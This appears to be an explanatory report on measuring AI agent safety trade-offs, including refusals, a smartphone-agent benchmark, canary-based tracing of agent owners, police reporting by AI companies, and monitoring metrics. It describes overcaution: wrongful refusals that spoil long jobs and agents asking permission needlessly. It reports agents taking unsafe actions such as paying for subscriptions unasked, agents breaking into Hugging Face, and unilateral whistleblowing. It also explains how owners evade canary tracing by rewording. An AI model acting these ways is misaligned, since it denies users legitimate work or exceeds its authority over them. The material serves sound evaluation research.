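A small rate of wrongful refusals matters more for agents because one refusal can spoil a long task. If an agent makes 40 requests to a model during a job, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly refused, about 2% of jobs will include at least one wrongful refusal. Evaluators should therefore count the legitimate jobs that fail as well as the legitimate requests that a model refuses.

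### Phone agents that are harmless because they can't act

An agent can also score well on avoiding harm because it is incompetent, like the agents in OpenAgentSafety that got stuck before they reached the danger. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones, asking each for its next action at 700 risky moments taken from real sessions in more than 130 apps. In one, a user has asked for a song, but the app requires a paid subscription first. A safe agent asks the user before paying, while an unsafe one taps the subscribe button. A third might tap an irrelevant part of the screen, which avoids the charge but shows no judgement.

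Five of the eight agents show why the third outcome matters. The figures are percentages of the 684 moments that a program could score:

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | No unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 75.4 |
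| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |

Gemini chose the safe action more than three times as often as AutoGLM, which mostly did nothing relevant. Even so, AutoGLM looks slightly safer than Gemini in the last column.

Tang and colleagues also ran some of the agents on 200 of the moments without screenshots. This made the agents look safer, because unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, but failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

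Skill and judgement were largely separate. Across the eight agents, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly (0.91) with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but only weakly (0.24) with choosing the safe action when an agent took a relevant one. Eight agents are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely.

The third category can include sensible actions that the researchers hadn't listed, as well as incompetent ones. In 98 of its 2,390 cases, the agent asked the user for help. Counting all of these as safe raised each agent's safe score by at most 4.8 points. The study used Chinese Android apps. It also judged one action at a time, so it can't show whether an agent would recover from a mistake.

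Every moment in the test is risky, so the test can't show whether an agent is too cautious. An agent that asked permission before each payment would do well on the subscription screen, but it would frustrate its user if it also asked before opening a calendar. Evaluators can measure this by including screens where the user has already given permission and the agent should proceed.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

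If companies could find the owner of a harmful agent afterwards, they might need to refuse fewer requests and monitor less beforehand. At present, the victim usually sees what the agent does but not who runs it, while the company hosting the AI model has the owner's account but doesn't know what the agent did in the outside world. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, each company investigated separately, and the source became clear only when they connected their findings.

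Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose to join the two halves with a canary, a distinctive signal planted where the agent will read it. The method has four steps:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary in a message, web page or file, and notes when the agent reads it.
2. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to the companies that host AI models.
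3. Each company searches its own logs for sessions in that window that contain the canary.
4. The company investigates the matching accounts, or passes them on for investigation or legal action.

A made-up reference code is enough unless the owner is hiding, in which case they can have another program reword everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues plant several ordinary features together, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech and a topic. The hosting company looks for sessions that contain most of them. The features have to matter to the agent's task, so that removing them makes the agent worse at it.

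With five planted features, the results were:

| Setting | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After targeted rewording | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An owner who knew the full list of possible features, but not which ones were in use, could defeat the method in most conversations through targeted rewording. In a separate test with nine features, however, this rewording doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. The high detection rates for web pages and hacking tasks may be somewhat inflated, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text to analyze.

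False matches are the main threat to innocent owners. If 10,000 other conversations are active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches along with the right one. A stricter setting with nine features found 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20% of the others, which would still be 20 accounts. The matches are therefore only leads, and suspending every matched account would mostly punish the wrong people.

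The proposal protects anonymity better than a public register of agents would. Owners don't have to register or identify themselves in advance, the search stays inside the hosting company, and the body that requests it never sees unrelated sessions. Chocron and colleagues also want companies to accept requests only from authorised bodies and to keep a record of them. But the method depends on companies keeping logs tied to accounts, and on someone deciding who is authorised. A government could plant a canary as easily as a fraud squad could, and use it to find out who runs an agent that criticises the government.

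The method also leaves gaps that a criminal can use. It can't reach owners who run a model on their own computers, and an account may be stolen. In the tenancy fraud, it could work if the landlord's AI agent answers the applicants' emails, but if the landlord sends the agreement himself, the applicants never deal with an agent and there is nowhere to plant anything.

### When AI companies tell the police about users

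An AI company that finds a threatening conversation faces the same choice as Waymo's remote staff, but with less information. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers examine conversations in which ChatGPT users appear to be planning to hurt others, and that it may inform the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

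That threshold drew criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content, but hadn't told the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI said it had since changed its criteria so that it would refer such a case to the police.

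The case is strong evidence that the old threshold could miss a killer, but it doesn't show how many harmless people would be reported under a lower one. Novelists, frightened teenagers and people who want help with violent thoughts all write things that resemble threats, and San Mateo shows how the police may respond to a report that sounds urgent. Some people may also stop confiding in chatbots, including a few who could have been talked out of violence by one.

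Companies could measure part of the loss of privacy by applying a proposed reporting threshold to past conversations. They could then publish how many accounts they would have reported to the police and, where outcomes are known, how many of those belonged to people who went on to hurt someone.

Whether an agent should contact the police on its own is a separate question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet. That seems right while false alarms are so hard to avoid. If an agent sees six tenancy agreements for one flat, it may have found a fraud, or the landlord may be redrafting the same contract.

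### Five measures to report together

Evaluators can expose these trade-offs by publishing five measures side by side:

| Measure | Driverless taxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Attacks stopped or cut short, compared with a baseline | Frauds and break-ins stopped, compared with a baseline |
| False alarms | Needless calls to the police or ambulance service | Innocent accounts suspended or reported |
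| Response time | From the start of a threat until someone helps | From the first sign of misuse until the company acts |
| Data collected | Hours of passengers that staff watch, and how long the company keeps the video | Conversations that staff read, and how long the company keeps the logs |
| Legitimate use lost | Innocent trips refused or ended early | Honest jobs refused or abandoned |

Suppose a taxi company compares three designs over a million trips of 15 minutes each, with ten serious threats among them. In the first, staff look into the cabin only when a passenger presses the help button. In the second, they also check alarms from software. In the third, they watch every ride. The results might be:

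| Measure | Help button | Software alarms | Constant watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks prevented | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Needless police calls | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| Typical response time | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Live video watched | 5 hours | 40 hours | 250,000 hours |
| Innocent trips ended early | 0 | 15 | 50 |

Constant watching would rank first on a score based on prevention alone. Compared with software alarms, it prevents one more attack but leads to 40 more needless police calls, 35 more ruined trips and nearly 250,000 more hours of watching passengers. Whether that is worth it depends partly on which attacks each design prevented, so the company should report those too. It could also let passengers choose stricter monitoring for a single ride, for example when they travel alone at night.
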